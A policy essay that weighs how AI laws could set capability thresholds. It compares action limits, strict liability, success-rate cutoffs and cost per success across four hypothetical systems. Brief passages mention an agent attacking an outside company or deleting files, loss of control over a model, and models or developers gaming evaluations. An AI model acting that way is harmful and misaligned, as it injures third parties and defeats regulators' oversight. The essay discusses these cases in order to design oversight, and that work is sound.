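Osogami would limit how many actions an AI agent may take in a row before a human intervenes. Developers would give the regulator a list of permitted actions, a maximum number of consecutive actions, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. In the simplest version, an agent may take T actions in a row once there is sufficient evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry a very low risk of catastrophe. He prefers counting actions because developers can define and record them, while nobody can list every state of the world that might lead to a catastrophe.

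The limit is the same whether an agent succeeds at 1% of its tasks or all of them, so the regulator does not need to measure how well the agent works. Frequency still matters, however, in the evidence that the agent is safe. If "very low risk" meant less than one catastrophe in a million sequences, the rule of three would require about 3 million sequences without a catastrophe before the agent could take one more action. A looser standard of one in 1,000 would require only about 3,000, and choosing between the two standards is as political as choosing a success rate.

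Repeated attempts are a bigger problem because, under a limit of 100 actions, a user could start 300 separate runs of 100 actions each. Osogami recognises that running more agents in parallel makes it more likely that one will find the best solution, or a dangerous loophole. He proposes counting the actions of cooperating agents together, so 300 runs that shared their results would count as 30,000 actions. But he has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. Runs that share nothing would also each stay within the limit, so an attacker who relies on rare success could use those instead.

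A developer could also fit more into each action, since writing one word might count as an action, and so might running a program that carries out thousands of steps. Osogami suggests counting only actions that affect the outside world, but which ones to include is still undecided.

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would instead restrict systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. Their developers would need to give extensive safety guarantees before development and deployment, and would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they took reasonable care. Developers of more limited systems would get some protection from strict liability. Aguirre defines intelligence as competence at cognitive tasks and sets the level for the full combination at or above top human ability. That level could refer to a system's typical run or its best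 one.

Strict liability makes the distinction less important, because the amount a developer owes depends on how often harm occurs. Suppose users make 1,000 harmful attempts a year with a system that succeeds 0.2% of the time, and each success does $1 million of damage. The developer can expect to pay $2 million a year. A court would still have to decide whether strict liability applies to the system, but not whether a 0.2% success rate makes it "capable". The approach fails for the largest harms, because a company with $10 billion can lose no more than that, whether the damage is $10 billion or $1 trillion.

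Aguirre also wants hard caps on the computing used to run AI systems, not only to train them. These caps would limit the number of attempts without anyone having to measure a success rate. But they would also limit honest users, and an attacker who needed only 100 attempts that each used little computing might never reach them.

### Four systems and five rules

Suppose a regulator tests four systems on 40-hour tasks. A succeeds in 55% of runs at $500 per run, B in 4% at $50, and C in 0.2% at $400. D fails all 300 runs, which doesn't rule out a success rate as high as about 1%. Assume for now that runs are independent and that each system has the same success rate on every task.

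| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost per success | $500 / 0.55 = $909 | $50 / 0.04 = $1,250 | $400 / 0.002 = $200,000 | At least 100 times the cost of a run |
| Runs for a 95% chance of at least one success | 4 | 74 | 1,497 | At least about 300 |
| Cost of those runs | $2,000 | $3,700 | $598,800 | At least 300 times the cost of a run |
| Chance of ever succeeding if 10% of failures end the campaign | 92% | 29% | 2% | At most 9% |

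The rules would cover the following systems:

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% cutoff | No | No | No | No |
| 50% cutoff | Yes | No | No | No |
| 10% horizon of 40 hours or more | Yes | No | No | No |
| Expected cost per success of $10,000 or less | Yes | Yes | No | No, if a run costs more than $100 |
| Any demonstrated success | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A success rate alone is a poor guide for misuse, as A and B show. B fails 24 times out of 25, but a buyer who can discard failures pays only about a third more per success than with A. The two systems fall on opposite sides of a 50% cutoff, or of a 10% horizon of 40 hours, but on the same side of the cost limit.

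C and D are hard to tell apart. A 300-run test of C has only a 45% chance of producing a success, so C would look like D in more than half of such tests. To have a 95% chance of seeing C succeed, the regulator would have to spend about $600,000 on each task. A rule that covers C and exempts D may in practice classify a system by whether it happened to succeed during the test.

The conditions of use can change the results. If checking each attempt costs $400, a success costs $1,636 with A and $11,250 with B, which puts B above the $10,000 limit. In a computer intrusion, the target's response shows whether the attack worked, so no separate check is needed and B stays below the limit. But if one failure in ten ends the campaign, A has a 92% chance of ever succeeding and B has a 29% chance. A regulator protecting a single well-guarded target therefore has good reason to treat A and B differently.

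C could also fall below the cost limit without changing. If prices fell tenfold a year, as in Irregular's illustration, C's cost per success would drop from $200,000 to $10,000 in about 16 months.

The assumption of equal success rates across tasks matters most for C. If C always finishes one particular task out of 500 and never finishes the others, a buyer needs only one $400 run to complete that task. If that task is a dangerous attack, the law should treat C like A. The regulator would learn this only by testing that task.

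### Light duties for rare success, heavy ones for dependable success

A legislature could attach different duties to different levels of reliability. Rare success could trigger notices to the regulator, further testing and security measures, while only dependable success would trigger a licence requirement or a ban. SB 53 already attaches a duty to single events, though these are incidents rather than successes on tasks. A developer must report even one critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone.

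Suppose a new law listed specific dangerous tasks and had two levels. A system with one confirmed success on a listed task would have lighter duties, and a system that succeeded in at least half of its attempts would need a licence. A would need a licence, B and C would have the lighter duties, and D would have none. If a useful product's one success turned out to be harmless, this law would do the product much less damage than a rule that bans any system after a single success.

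This design would let B's developer sell it without a licence, even though an attacker with $3,700 has a 95% chance of success with it. The legislature could fix this by also requiring a licence when the expected cost per success is below $10,000, but only for harms where failed attempts barely hinder the attacker. B would then need a licence if the listed task were breaking into any one of thousands of ordinary businesses, but not if it were staying hidden in a bank's network for three months.

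Even the lighter duties can amount to a ban on releasing open weights. A company that runs a model only on its own computers can keep the weights secure at relatively little cost, but a developer who wants to publish them cannot comply at all. If one success in 500 attempts triggered that duty, C's developer could never publish its weights. That may be right for a biological weapon, but it is hard to justify for a hacking task that costs $200,000 per success. The legislature should decide this case openly, because the regulator cannot impose a licence on copies that the public already has.

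### How many systems a rule would cover

The list of tasks is mainly what keeps the rule from covering too much. If ordinary software projects counted, the lighter duties would apply even to fairly old models. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On METR's logistic curve with a shared slope, it would finish about 8% of 40-hour tasks, though this estimate goes far beyond the tasks on which METR measured the model. A regulator who received a notice about every such project would have little time for the dangerous ones.

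False successes would add to the number of notices. A test with 20 listed tasks and 300 runs of each has 6,000 runs. If the scoring program wrongly passes one failed run in 1,000, a system that cannot do any of the tasks will produce six false successes on average, and almost certainly at least one. The law could presume that a system with a recorded pass meets the threshold, much as the EU does for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and give the developer a fixed period to show that the scoring was wrong or that the method would not work outside the test. The lighter duties could apply during that period, but a ban should wait until the pass is confirmed.

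The burden of proof matters for dependable success as well. If A succeeds in 55 of 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 45% to 65%. Because that range includes 50%, the test cannot establish whether A succeeds at least half the time. The law will therefore exempt A if a regulator has to prove that it does, and cover A if the developer has to prove that it doesn't.

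One solution is to make the burden of proof depend on the duty. To avoid giving notice or doing further testing, the developer would have to show that the highest plausible success rate is below the threshold. To impose a ban, the regulator would have to show that the lowest plausible rate is above it. Uncertain results would then lead to more testing instead of an immediate ban. A 100-run test would justify paying for a few hundred more runs, but not banning A.

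### Fair notice to developers

Developers need to know whether the law will let them use a model before they spend money on training it. They can't measure its success rate until it is trained, and forecasts are uncertain. The Sanders-Casar bill would have developers submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call. A law that uses success rates could have the same two stages, with computing power determining who has to submit a plan and test results determining what the developer may do with the finished model.

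A developer could still get an unpleasant surprise at the second stage, though testing early versions during training would give some warning. The regulator could publish the listed tasks in general terms but keep the exact tests secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass or fail them. A fixed version of the tests should apply to each model.

The numbers probably belong in regulations rather than in the statute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that agencies can usually change a definition faster than a legislature can amend a law, and often know more about the subject. But courts can strike down a regulation on grounds that do not apply to a statute, and American courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. A statute that only told an agency to regulate "highly autonomous" systems would invite a lawsuit over whether 4% success was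 enough. A safer statute would name the harms and duties and explicitly give the agency power to choose tasks, success rates and budgets.

SB 1047 also had a sensible safeguard against delay. It would have required a state agency to set new computing thresholds by January 2027 and kept the statute's numbers in force if the agency failed to act. A law based on success rates could similarly start with defaults of 300 runs per task and a $10,000 limit.

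Under a vague definition, some cautious companies will comply with rules that do not apply to them, and others will break the law without realising it. The risk is greater for small developers, who can afford fewer tests. At $500 a run, 300 runs on each of 20 tasks would cost A's developer $3 million, while B's developer would pay $300,000. The government could pay for testing or share the results of cheaper screening tests, though a screening test with only a few runs per task would miss many rare successes.

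### Testing less, and reporting only averages

A fixed number of runs by an independent tester removes much of the developer's incentive to test less before release, but it does not cover what the developer learns later. Staff may see a dangerous success while using the model, and a rule limited to official tests would let them ignore it. The law could require developers to report those successes and treat concealment more harshly than the success itself. American aviation regulators waive penalties for many honest mistakes that pilots report promptly, and a similar protection could make early reporting the safer choice for an AI company.

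Developers could also use averages to avoid the law. If B scores 4% because it always finishes the same two tasks out of 50, and one of those tasks is a listed attack, the regulator cannot tell this from the average alone.

The developer can also lower the average by choosing the tasks. A succeeds on 55% of its runs, but if the developer adds an equal number of tasks that no current system can do, the average falls to 27.5% without any change in A. The regulator should therefore choose the tasks and apply the cutoff to each listed danger separately.

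When results are reported separately for each task, some will be high by chance. With ten runs on each of 50 tasks, a system with a true success rate of 30% on every task would be expected to score at least 50% on seven or eight of them. The regulator should therefore rerun those tasks and base any licence or ban on the new runs alone.

Developers should also have to report what happened in the runs that failed. A record of each task's successes, failures and costs would let the regulator calculate every measure in the tables above, but it would not show whether an agent attacked an outside company or deleted somebody's files before failing. The definition of an adverse incident in S. 2938 is a better model for that part of the report because it includes attempts, so it applies whether or not the agent finished its task.
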